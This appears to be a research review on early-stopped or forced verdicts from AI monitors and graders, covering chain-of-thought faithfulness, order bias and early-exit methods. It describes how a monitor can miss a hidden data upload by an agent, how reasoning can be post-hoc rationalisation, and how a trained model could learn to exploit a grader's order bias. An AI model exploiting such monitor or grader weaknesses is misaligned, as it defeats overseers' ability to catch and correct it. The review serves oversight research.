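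On the training problems, 478 rules met the strictest standard, but none of them met it on the problems used for selection. This suggests how a study could report a success that doesn't hold up on other problems.

In Mo and colleagues' tests, the released version of CertaIndex, which stops the reasoning when repeated answers agree, lost 56 points of accuracy on one model and 70 on the other at its default setting. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller losses from a separate reproduction, 12 points for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation and 2 points for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, though the Qwen3 model saved only 3% of its tokens. Different settings may explain part of the disagreement, since the average loss in Mo and colleagues' tests fell from 63 to 32 points when they required eight matching answers instead of three.

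### Reading confidence at a pause in the reasoning

In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) proposed DEER, which uses a different signal for early stopping, the model's confidence in a trial answer. When the model writes a word such as "Wait", which usually marks the end of one line of thought, DEER replaces the word with a request for a trial answer. Confidence is the average probability of the most likely token at each position in that answer, so a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95 has a confidence of 0.97. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, DEER ends the reasoning. Otherwise it discards the trial answer and the model continues reasoning. In the version published in 2026, Yang and colleagues report chains 19.1 to 80.1% shorter across 11 models, with slightly higher accuracy.

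Mo and colleagues ran the same tests on DEER, and it met all three standards. At the most cautious setting that passed, it lost 0.33 points of accuracy and saved 28.2% of tokens. It also passed on new problems and on two models they had not used before.

DEER differs from the agreement rules in both what it measures and where in the chain it measures it, so the experiment swapped each of these separately. The table gives the largest saving each combination achieved while losing no more than 1 point.

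| What the rule reads | At fixed intervals | At pauses in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Confidence | 13.9% | 28.3% |

Both changes increased the saving, but only the combination of confidence and natural pauses met all three standards. At a 10% saving, the agreement rules lost 3.8 points of accuracy at natural pauses, more than the 2.7 they lost at fixed intervals.

DEER needs a very high threshold. It lost a third of a point at 0.995 and 11.4 points at 0.90. Other tests are less favourable. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) found that Qwen3 models were overconfident in their trial answers, and that checking whether the model would end its reasoning by itself after giving one worked better. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026), stopping on a single confidence reading gave 44% accuracy on hard mathematics, compared with 55%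 for full reasoning. Min and colleagues found that DEER made one 8-billion-parameter model use 31% more tokens than full reasoning, because the trial answers used more tokens than the early stops saved.

Wu and colleagues found that models often keep reasoning in their answers after a cut, and this happens with DEER too. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, counted how often a model stopped by DEER kept reasoning in its answer and then wrote a second closing marker. QwQ-32B did so in 33.9% of cases and Qwen3-14B in only 1.3%. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, which they examined more closely on MATH-500, never did so after ending its reasoning by itself.

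The same model continued reasoning after a forced close on 99 MATH-500 problems. Koh and colleagues reran these problems after making the model attend more strongly to the inserted marker. Its answers became less than half as long, and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. So at least some of the extra reasoning was useful, and DEER had stopped those chains too early.

### Using agreement after the reasoning repeats itself

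Min and colleagues' method, PUMA, also relies on agreement between trial answers, but it requests them only at steps that a small model flags as adding nothing new. The small model makes this judgment by comparing each reasoning step with the one before. PUMA stops the chain if the answers at two flagged steps match, the first has a confidence above 0.98, and the confidence has not dropped noticeably by the second. A fallback can also stop long chains that keep repeating themselves.

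Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA saved 26.2% of tokens without lowering average accuracy. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, accuracy was 60.2% with PUMA and 58.0% with full reasoning, though nearly all of that gain came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points without the check for repetition, 2.9 without the agreement requirement, and 6.5 without the confidence requirement. Requiring agreement therefore improves accuracy when other evidence already suggests that the reasoning is over. When the same researchers reproduced Liu and Wang's rule, which uses agreement alone, accuracy on this model fell by 23 points.

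### A stable verdict from an overseer

None of these papers tests a monitor or a grader, so the size of the effect on oversight is unknown. Agreement between repeated answers is probably even weaker evidence there. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so a model that is guessing may reveal this by changing its answer. A monitor has only two labels and defaults to "harmless". In the invented log, every request made before the monitor considers step 31 could return "harmless", and no number of matching verdicts would reveal the upload it had yet to consider. A run of "harmful" verdicts is perhaps better evidence, because something must have moved the monitor away from its default.

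Rewording the request is also a weaker test when there are only two labels. If two wordings each independently produced "harmless" for a random 95% of logs, regardless of content, their verdicts would still agree on $0.95^2+0.05^2=90.5\%$ of them.

The more successful signals could fail on the same log. After thirty ordinary steps, the monitor may be highly confident that the agent is harmless. The monitor's reasoning may also have become repetitive, with sentence after sentence describing a routine edit, so a detector like PUMA's might signal that nothing new was coming.

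Repeated asking also takes more computation, because the model must process all the text so far for each request unless the serving software can reuse its earlier work. Without that reuse, the fixed schedules in Mo and colleagues' search would have required the model to process 11 to 53 times as many tokens as the full chains contained. For a monitor reading long logs, finishing the reasoning would usually take less computation than answering repeatedly along the way.

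To fill this gap, the company could add a second wording of the request to the earlier test, which forces verdicts at several cuts. It could then count how often a run of "harmless" verdicts later turned into "harmful", separately for harmful and harmless logs. Until it has those counts, it should treat a forced verdict that stays the same over many requests as weak evidence that the monitor had finished reasoning.

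## Tests of whether the written reasoning determines the answer

The monitor in the invented case might have answered "harmless" even without its reassuring notes. Researchers test for this by removing or altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

### The early-answering test

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues devised the early-answering test to detect post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after it has settled on a conclusion. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, starting with no reasoning, and forced an answer from each truncated version. They then counted how often these answers matched the one from the full chain. If most early answers match, the later sentences probably had little effect on the answer.

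Let $m(f)$ be the share of chains whose answer already matches the final one after a fraction $f$ of the reasoning. The summary score is the area over this curve,

$$\text{AOC}=1-\int_0^1 m(f)\,df.$$

If a grader's forced verdict matches its final verdict in 60% of cases with no reasoning, and that share rises linearly to 100% with the full reasoning, the average match rate is 80% and the area over the curve (AOC) is 0.20. An AOC of zero means that no cut changed the answer.

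Lanham and colleagues ran the test on a 175-billion-parameter assistant that predates today's reasoning models. Its reasoning chains averaged four sentences. In a second test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model rewrite the rest of the chain. The table gives results for five of their eight tasks.

| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, inserted mistake | Accuracy gained from reasoning (points) |
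|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. A model can rely on its reasoning without becoming much more accurate. Reasoning changed answers second most often on LogiQA but raised accuracy there by only one percentage point, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

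The score can also reflect habits unrelated to reasoning. For example, a weak model that always picks option A will never change its answer. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, corrected a simpler version of the measure for such habits, and smaller models then looked much less unfaithful. The corrected score closely followed accuracy ($R^2=0.74$), so it may mostly measure how well a model can do the task. If a monitor answers "harmless" whenever it is unsure, its score would also reflect that habit.

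Some later work counts correct answers instead of matching ones. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) measures accuracy at every fifth of the chain and takes a high AOC to mean that the model needs its reasoning. With that scoring, a question the model gets wrong at every cut appears to show heavy reliance on the reasoning, even if the answer never changed.

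### Measuring the answer's probability

A forced answer can stay the same while the model becomes much less confident in it. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, therefore measure probabilities. For a question $q$, reasoning steps $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and final answer $a$, removing step $i$ and everything after it lowers the log-probability of the answer by

$$D_i=\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_n)-\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}).$$

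Suppose a grader with full reasoning prefers essay A to essay B.

| Reasoning kept | Probability of "A" | Forced verdict | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.96 | A | 0 |
| Three quarters | 0.80 | A | 0.18 |
| Half | 0.48 | B | 0.69 |
| A quarter | 0.32 | B | 1.10 |
| None | 0.24 | B | 1.39 |

A drop of 0.69 means the full reasoning made the final answer twice as likely. The verdict changes only once, between half and three quarters of the chain, but the probabilities show that every quarter contributed.

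For a baseline version of Qwen3-8B, Swaroop and colleagues found an average drop of 3.47 on GSM8K, which means the removed reasoning typically made the final answer about 32 times as likely. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, the drop was only 0.15, a factor of 1.2.

Part of this difference comes from the type of answer. A model that starts out undecided between "yes" and "no" gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.5, so the drop can't exceed $\log 2\approx 0.69$ even if the reasoning fully determines the answer. A numerical answer might start at a probability of 0.001, which allows a drop of up to 6.9. A monitor's score on "harmful" or "harmless" verdicts therefore can't be compared with a score on arithmetic.

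Tests that remove the reasoning can rank models' faithfulness in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared two reasoning models on science questions where adding a hint to the prompt had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its chains, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. But blocking access to the reasoning shifted Qwen3-8B's answer probabilities less than the distillation's, so Qwen3-8B scored as less faithful on this measure.

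Jia and colleagues distinguish three properties of a faithful chain of thought. It is sufficient if it contains enough to determine the answer, complete if it includes everything in the prompt that influenced the answer, and necessary if the answer depends on it. A chain can have any of these without the others. Truncating a chain tests only necessity, so it can't reveal that the chain left out a hint in the prompt that influenced the answer.

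### When the answer stops changing

Newer models write much longer chains. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of such chains. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. The 760-token figure appears to ignore brief changes of answer. If every change counts, their results average about 550 tokens across the four kinds of task.

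These averages combine very different tasks. The table gives the share of queries in which the answer changed at least once, even briefly, so its figures are higher than the 32%.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 2.3% | 12.7% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 41.4% | 43.9% |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 25.3% |
| Mathematics with numerical answers | 80.6% | 90.1% |

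An overseer chooses from only a few labels, as in tool choice, but the decisive evidence may come late, as in mathematics. Datta and colleagues did not test an oversight task, so it is unclear whether their tool-choice or mathematics results are the better guide.

On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B switched to another answer and back within a few sentences about twice per reasoning chain. If the reasoning is cut off during one of these brief switches, the forced verdict could reflect the temporary answer.

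Task difficulty explains some of the spread. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on MMLU, the easier benchmark, forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain, well before a second model could identify the answer by reading the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy started much lower and rose gradually.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) excluded easy cases by keeping only chains where reasoning clearly raised the model's confidence and the model could not answer correctly without it. Even then, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, and the answer stayed the same afterwards. The boundary often came after 13 to 23% of the tokens in a Gemma 4 model and after 43 to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B.

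They also changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics by up to 5 and forced a new answer. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model gave its original answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it. With 50% changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text has little or no influence on the answer. That seems right when the text is left as the model wrote it, which is the case that matters for truncation. But 28% of answers changed when half the later numbers were wrong, so the model was still using that text, although it may just have copied an altered final result. The comparison with early errors is also uneven, because those runs contained no later text that could have corrected the errors.

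### Reading an answer before the reasoning starts

If a model settles on an answer before it reasons, researchers may be able to find that answer in its internal activity. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call this a pre-committed answer in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They studied five small chat models, none specially trained to reason, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each, they built a probe, a simple classifier that reads internal activity, and applied it at the last token before the reasoning.

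They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 pairings of model and task. It was 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most. This suggests that the models worked out more of those answers as they wrote.

A probe might pick up something that only accompanies the answer, so Cox and colleagues also steered the models. While a model wrote, they added the probe's direction to its internal activity to push it towards the opposite answer. This often changed the answer, and did so more often than pushes of equal size in unrelated directions. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support its new, wrong answer. Others stated true facts and drew a conclusion that did not follow. But the push continued while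 the models wrote their final answers, so it may have acted partly on the answer itself rather than on an earlier decision.

The evidence is weaker for reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, the probes did much worse on three of the four tasks, and steering towards the opposite answer had a negligible effect compared with steering in unrelated directions. They suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write.

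Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found stronger effects in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call an external tool. Before the first reasoning token, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether it pushed toward or away from a tool call. Steering along an unrelated direction reversed no decisions.

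In one case, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music when it was not steered, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning than without it. On one benchmark, the strongest steering made it call a tool in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. Switching reasoning on should not have made much difference if the model were only justifying a decision it had already made, as the earlier evidence seems to suggest. Part of the effect may have passed through the written text, though a longer response also gives the steering more tokens to act on.

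### Verdicts that survive a cut and reasons that matter

A company that truncates its overseer's reasoning wants the verdict to stay the same and the written reasons to explain it. These aims conflict because forcing a verdict early loses little when the missing reasoning would not have changed it, but in that case the written reasons may not have produced the verdict either. The reasons are more informative if the verdict depends on them, though truncation may then remove the part that would have changed it.

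Training a model to reason faithfully can make its answers more sensitive to truncation. Swaroop and colleagues trained models to rely more on their written steps. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the average drop in the final answer's log-probability from truncation rose from 3.47 to 4.66. This means the missing reasoning made the final answer about 106 times as likely, up from 32 times before the training. A grader trained this way would probably give more informative reasons but less reliable forced verdicts.

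The conflict is milder if the cut comes just after the commitment boundary, when the model has done the reasoning it needed and its answer no longer changes. A fixed token budget is set without regard to this boundary, but Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect it. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, the probe signalled at most two sentences after the boundary in 92% of chains and too early in 6%. On other tasks, it signalled too early in up to 20% of chains.

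Even if an overseer's forced and natural verdicts agreed perfectly, the overseer could still be inaccurate or give dishonest reasons. Suppose two graders each compare 100 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, with a reference solution available.

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts forced halfway that match the final one | 96 | 96 |
| Correct final verdicts | 60 | 97 |
| What determines the verdict | Which answer is longer | Which answer matches the reference |
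| Reason it writes | "More rigorous" | "Matches the reference value of 12" |

The early-answering test can't distinguish these graders, but the company could distinguish them by changing the input instead of the reasoning. If it pads the shorter answer with harmless filler, Grader 1 will often switch its verdict without mentioning length, while Grader 2's verdict should stay the same.

### Other explanations for an unchanged answer

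Even if an unchanged answer means the reasoning was post-hoc, that reasoning may still be a true account of how the model reached the answer. With an easy question such as 7 × 8, someone who knows the answer at once can still give a true explanation of why it is 56. Lanham and colleagues found that answers to addition problems changed less often when the sums were easier or the models larger, and they point out that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

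More worryingly, the same pattern appears when a model strongly favours an answer before it reasons. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated the strength of this initial preference. When Mistral-7B had a strong preference on common-sense questions, it wrote shorter chains that focused on its preferred answer and gave fewer reasons against the others. Reasoning also tended not to change whether its answer was right. The initial preference may have shaped the reasoning, which then led back to the same answer. These are correlations, but they suggest that such a chain could influence the answer without changing it.

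The inference also fails when a model uses its reasoning to check an answer it already has. Suppose a grader is right on first impression in 90 of 100 cases, then works through each problem and corrects 8 of its 10 mistakes. The verdict stays the same in 92 cases, so most of the reasoning looks unnecessary. But if the software cuts off the reasoning before the check, the error rate rises from 2% to 10%.

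A model that would give the same answer without its reasoning may also follow that reasoning when it is present. Cox and colleagues replaced chains of thought with either an ellipsis or a lightly edited version that implied the wrong answer. On questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, the ellipsis changed 2 to 14% of answers and the misleading chain changed 52 to 78%. So a monitor that would have judged a log correctly without reasoning could still be misled by a mistake in its unfinished reasoning.

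### What partial reasons tell a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer receives the monitor's forced verdict of "harmless" along with its reasoning up to token 1,000. The reasoning breaks off at the upload, which is a good reason to examine step 31. The reviewer can also check any factual claims in the reasoning against the log. For example, a statement that an address is missing from the project's settings is useful if true, whether or not it influenced the verdict.

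The written reasoning doesn't establish why the monitor answered "harmless". It may be fluent and consistent with the verdict, but the steered argument about Messi was also fluent and consistent with its answer. Even if the reasoning doesn't mention the upload, the monitor may have registered it. If the partial reasoning points towards "harmful" and the verdict is "harmless", the reviewer should rely on neither and check the log.

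To test whether the written reasoning determines the answer, the reviewer has to run the monitor again. Each comparison should include enough repeats to rule out chance and use the same wording for the request, since wording alone can change an early answer.

| Change | Result | What the reviewer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the partial reasoning | Same verdict | The verdict did not need the reasoning, which may still be true |
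| Delete the partial reasoning | Different verdict | The reasoning influenced the verdict, though other things may have too |
| Remove the upload from the log but keep the reasoning | Different verdict | The monitor responded to the upload, even if it never mentioned it |

Such tests may be least useful when the verdict is wrong. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared measures based on models' behaviour with human judgements of whether the reasoning was faithful. For correct answers, the measures had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. For incorrect answers, which accounted for 69% of the unfaithful cases, none was detectably better than chance. A language model asked to judge the reasoning scored 0.83 on correct answers and 0.68 on incorrect ones. Forced verdicts are wrong more often than natural ones, so their reviewers will more often face cases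 where unfaithfulness is harder to detect.

Even complete reasoning may not determine the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models sometimes justified answers that came from biases they didn't state, even on naturally worded questions. Models trained to reason did this less often, but still did it.

Asking the monitor a separate question may be more productive than studying its unfinished reasons. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested graders that could label the evidence on a claim as conflicting but sometimes wrongly chose one side. When Xu asked two of them separately whether the evidence was mixed, they answered yes in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly chosen a side, compared with under 12% of those where choosing a side was correct. Xu did not study interrupted reasoning, but a reviewer could similarly ask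 the monitor, in a new request, whether any step sends data to an outside address.

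## Graders made to answer with little or no reasoning

Most of the evidence so far comes from exam questions, but several studies have tested graders directly, mainly by comparing their verdicts with and without reasoning. A grader can end up with little reasoning in three ways, and results for one may not apply to the others.

| Condition | What the grader does | What it has written by the time of its verdict |
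|---|---|---|
| Never reasoning | Answers at once | Nothing, or a brief explanation |
| Planning for a short budget | Picks a quick check, because it knows its limit | A short, finished argument |
| Cut off midway | Starts a full comparison and loses the rest | The beginning of a longer argument |

A grader comparing two essays might normally spend 400 tokens on each. With a stated limit of 100 tokens, it can compare just the two conclusions. If the software instead cuts it off at 400 tokens without warning, it has notes on the first essay and none on the second. Only the cutoff without warning produces a forced verdict in the sense used so far.

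### Reading the verdict from the first token

In the extreme case, the grader writes nothing, and the software takes whichever permitted label is more likely as the first token of its reply. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) lists several places where this happens. Some evaluation packages score the permitted answers only against each other, and constrained decoding rules out any other first token. AlpacaEval 2.0, which ranks chatbots by how often a grader prefers their answers, computes its main score from the probabilities of a single token.

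Like a monitor cut off in mid-analysis, the grader may have been about to write something other than a label, in which case both labels were unlikely to come next.

Villuri and colleagues tested five small models as judges: three Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The judges compared pairs of answers from two benchmarks, JudgeBench (620 pairs, mostly technical questions) and LLMBar (419 pairs, mostly short instruction-following tasks). Each judge was given every pair in both orders and had to reply with a single character. The researchers read the first-token verdict, then let the same judge write up to 500 tokens and looked for a verdict in the text. If they found none, they tried again with a limit of 1,500.

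The first-token and written verdicts differed most on 924 pairs, all from the Qwen3 judges on JudgeBench, where the judge would not have opened with a verdict in at least one answer order. Swapping the answers' order switched the first-token verdict to the other answer on 89.7% of these pairs and the written verdict on 47.5%. In 827 of the 829 first-token reversals, the judge picked whichever answer came first.

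A judge that guessed at random would reverse its verdict on about half the pairs, so the written verdicts were no more consistent than guesses. Writing mainly stopped these judges' errors from all favouring the same position. It did not make the judges competent on the pairs they found hard.

It is hard to predict how often a judge will fail to open with a verdict. Qwen3-8B opened with a verdict in both orders on 51% of JudgeBench pairs when the labels were X and Y, and on 68% when they were 1 and 2. On LLMBar with X and Y, it always did. Llama and Phi almost always opened with a verdict, so the experiment can't show whether they have the same fault when they open with something else. All five judges had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

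Judges sometimes open with a verdict for one answer and then argue their way to the other. This happened on up to 5.5% of the pairs where a judge opened with a verdict.

### Why an accuracy check misses the fault

In an invented example, a grader sees two answers to "What is 17 × 24?", one saying 408 (correct) and the other 398. The grader has a 94% chance of starting with some working, a 4% chance of writing "X" and a 2% chance of writing "Y".

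| | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Answer labelled X | 408 | 398 |
| Answer labelled Y | 398 | 408 |
| Probability of "X" as first token | 4% | 4% |
| Probability of "Y" as first token | 2% | 2% |
| First-token verdict | X, so 408 | X, so 398 |
| Verdict after working it out | X, so 408 | Y, so 408 |

The first-token verdict is right once and wrong once, and so is any verdict that reverses with the order. A pair that reverses therefore always contributes 50% accuracy. If $f$ is the share of pairs that reverse and $c$ is the accuracy on the pairs that don't, average accuracy over both orders is

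$$A=\frac{f}{2}+(1-f)\,c.$$

If $c$ is 60% for both readings on the 924 pairs, the measured reversal rates give an accuracy of 51.0% for first-token verdicts and 55.3% for written ones. The 42-point gap in reversals therefore produces a 4-point gap in accuracy on these pairs. If such pairs make up a quarter of the benchmark, the overall accuracy gap is about 1 point. If $c$ is 50%, there is no accuracy gap.

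In seven of ten combinations of judge, benchmark and labels, the two readings differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the largest difference was 6.7 points. Villuri and colleagues found that on pairs where the readings gave different verdicts, accuracy was close to chance under both. A company that checked only accuracy would probably conclude that reading the first token is harmless. Counting how often the verdict changes between readings would reveal the problem, and it doesn't require an answer key.

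Villuri and colleagues conclude that the fault misleads people who audit a grader much more than people who use one. An auditor who reads the first tokens will overstate the order bias of a grader that normally writes out its reasoning before deciding. Their conclusion about users seems right when the answer order is random and only average accuracy matters, but it is less reassuring if the software always puts the same system's answer first.

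They also suggest saving compute by reading the first token and letting the judge write only when that token is not a verdict. In their tests, the judge wrote in 14.5% of cases.

### Order bias in newer graders

Graders built to answer without writing show the same bias, but less severely. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared eight decision models, including Jev, with seven language models that explained their reasoning before giving a verdict. To separate bias from chance, the researchers subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they sent the same prompt twice.

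All eight decision models had an order bias, although they were instructed to ignore the order of the answers. Swapping the answers changed about 8 in 100 of Jev's verdicts beyond chance, and 24 in 100 of the worst model's. For the five language models from 2026, it changed at most 6 in 100.

Explaining first is not enough to remove order bias, since the two language models from 2024 also explained their verdicts and had figures of 37 and 21. Lukassen and colleagues say their design can't separate the effect of the missing explanation from that of the decision models' training, the form of the request or the way the verdict is read.

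A decision model's confidence gives some indication of whether its verdict will change under a bias test. Across most of the bias tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. The company can also ask in both orders and average the probabilities, which removes order bias by construction but doubles the cost. In the 17 × 24 example, the first-token probability of the correct answer is 67% in one order and 33% in the other, so the company sees an average of 50%, which is a tie rather than a preference for a wrong answer.

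### Which comparisons need reasoning

Two studies switched the reasoning of Qwen3 judges on and off, so they compare full reasoning with no reasoning. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used RewardBench and scored each pair of responses in both orders. Their results for the 4-billion-parameter judge follow.

| Kind of comparison | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Gain (points) |
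|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 19.0 |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 18.7 |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 3.5 |
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1.0 |

Reasoning also made this judge's verdicts less dependent on the order of the answers. The share of verdicts that stayed the same after the answers were swapped rose from 83.4% to 91.3% on average. It rose from 76.4% to 96.4% in mathematics and code, and stayed at 95.3% in ordinary chat.

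For safety comparisons, a detailed scoring guide helped more than reasoning did. With a guide that defined a proper refusal, the judge scored 95.3% without reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety judgements depend on applying a policy, which a checklist makes explicit. A company whose safety grader performs poorly should probably improve its instructions before buying more reasoning tokens.

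Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar pattern across three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and code, but on safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes reduced accuracy. In one comparison, reasoning raised the overall accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 82.2% to 87.9% and used about six times as many tokens. The judges in non-reasoning mode still wrote a short explanation, so accuracy could drop further if they gave a verdict with no explanation at all.

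In one of their examples, reasoning corrected the judge's verdict. Two answers to a mathematics problem gave different counts of the factors of 7 in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Without reasoning, the judge preferred the more detailed answer, which left out the second factor of 7 in 49. With reasoning, it counted 8 factors itself and chose the correct answer. In another example, about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the judge was right without reasoning, but when it reasoned, it brought in side issues and switched to the wrong answer.

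Graders are unreliable at deciding when they need to reason. When Zhang and colleagues asked the Qwen3 judges whether they needed reasoning for a given comparison, they answered yes more than 99% of the time. A separate model trained to make this choice for them matched or beat the accuracy of always reasoning, with roughly half the compute, on data similar to its training data.

### Verdicts within ten tokens

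*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. It tested how well 16 judges, each with up to 14 billion parameters, could decide whether another model's answer to a question was correct. In one setting, the judge had 10 tokens and was told to reply with a single word. In the other, it had 8,192 tokens and was told to reason step by step. The first setting is an extreme case of planning for a short budget, because the judge was told how to answer within the limit.

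Thirteen judges could run both with reasoning and in the quick-verdict setting. In mathematics, 8 of the 13 were more accurate with quick verdicts, and the judges that benefited gained 2 to 7 points on individual datasets. On general questions, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, 8 of the 13 did better with reasoning. Qwen3-4B answered 71.4% of the pronoun questions correctly with 10 tokens and 94.6% with 8,192.

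Most of this disappears in the overall averages. Qwen3-4B scored 87.6% with quick verdicts and 87.8% with reasoning across all eight sets of questions, so a company looking only at those figures would think the token budget made no difference.

The results on mathematics probably disagree because Laddha and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer, while the judges in *Reasoning Is Not Free* had to work out for themselves which answer was right. A judge that knows the answer is 408 only has to check whether the student also wrote 408. The scoring may also have favoured quick verdicts. It counted a student's work as correct if the final answer matched, so a judge that reasoned through the steps and rejected a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning would have been marked wrong.

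Reasoning seemed to help a lot when models scored conversations on a five-point scale. The scores from Phi-4, the best judge of right and wrong answers, had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with those of much larger models. Its reasoning version reached 0.57, though it had also received extra training.

Reasoning can also make a judge easier to influence. When Laddha and colleagues told Phi-4-mini to be strict, its accuracy fell by about 1 point with 10 tokens of reasoning and 12 points with 8,192. They suggest that a longer chain contains more text for the instruction to affect.

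### Consistency without a written explanation

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six candidate answers each. The judges compared every pair of answers in both orders, first with an explanation before the verdict and then with the verdict alone. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set and from one capable model in the hard set. For four of the judges, the table gives the share of pairs that received inconsistent verdicts in the two orders.

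| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

Without an explanation, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set, but only 7 did on the hard set. Feng and colleagues suggest that on the hard set, weaker judges need the explanation and the best ones don't, but this doesn't fit all their data. GPT-4o-mini, one of the less consistent judges, improved from 50.2% to 41.7% on the hard set without an explanation. Qwen3-4B hardly changed, while the larger Qwen3-30B got much worse.

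The researchers told the judges to output only a verdict, but some, such as Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models and may have reasoned before answering. In a separate test of planning for a budget, GPT-OSS-120B became somewhat more consistent as its reasoning effort went from low to high.

Consistency isn't accuracy, but inconsistency on the hard set matters for training, which often involves comparing several answers from the same model.

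### What order errors could do to training

None of these studies trained a model on grades with a measured order error, so the effects described here are inferred. These effects depend mostly on how the software orders the answers.

Suppose a grader always picks the first answer on 30% of pairs and is right 90% of the time on the rest. If the order of the answers is random, the grader is right on about half of that 30%, and 78% of the time overall. This mostly adds noise, which more data can partly offset. But the noise may be concentrated on technical questions, where graders more often try to work through the problem before answering. The trained model would then learn least from the comparisons that are hardest to judge.

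A fixed order would be worse. If the software always puts the new model's answer first and an older model's second, the new model wins all of the 30%. Even if the two models are equally good, the new one would win 65% of comparisons, and the developers would wrongly conclude that it is better.

The new model might also learn to exploit this. Because its answer always comes first, it wins whenever the grader is not ready to give a verdict. Training could then reward long or technical answers, correct or not, that make the grader inclined to start with an analysis.

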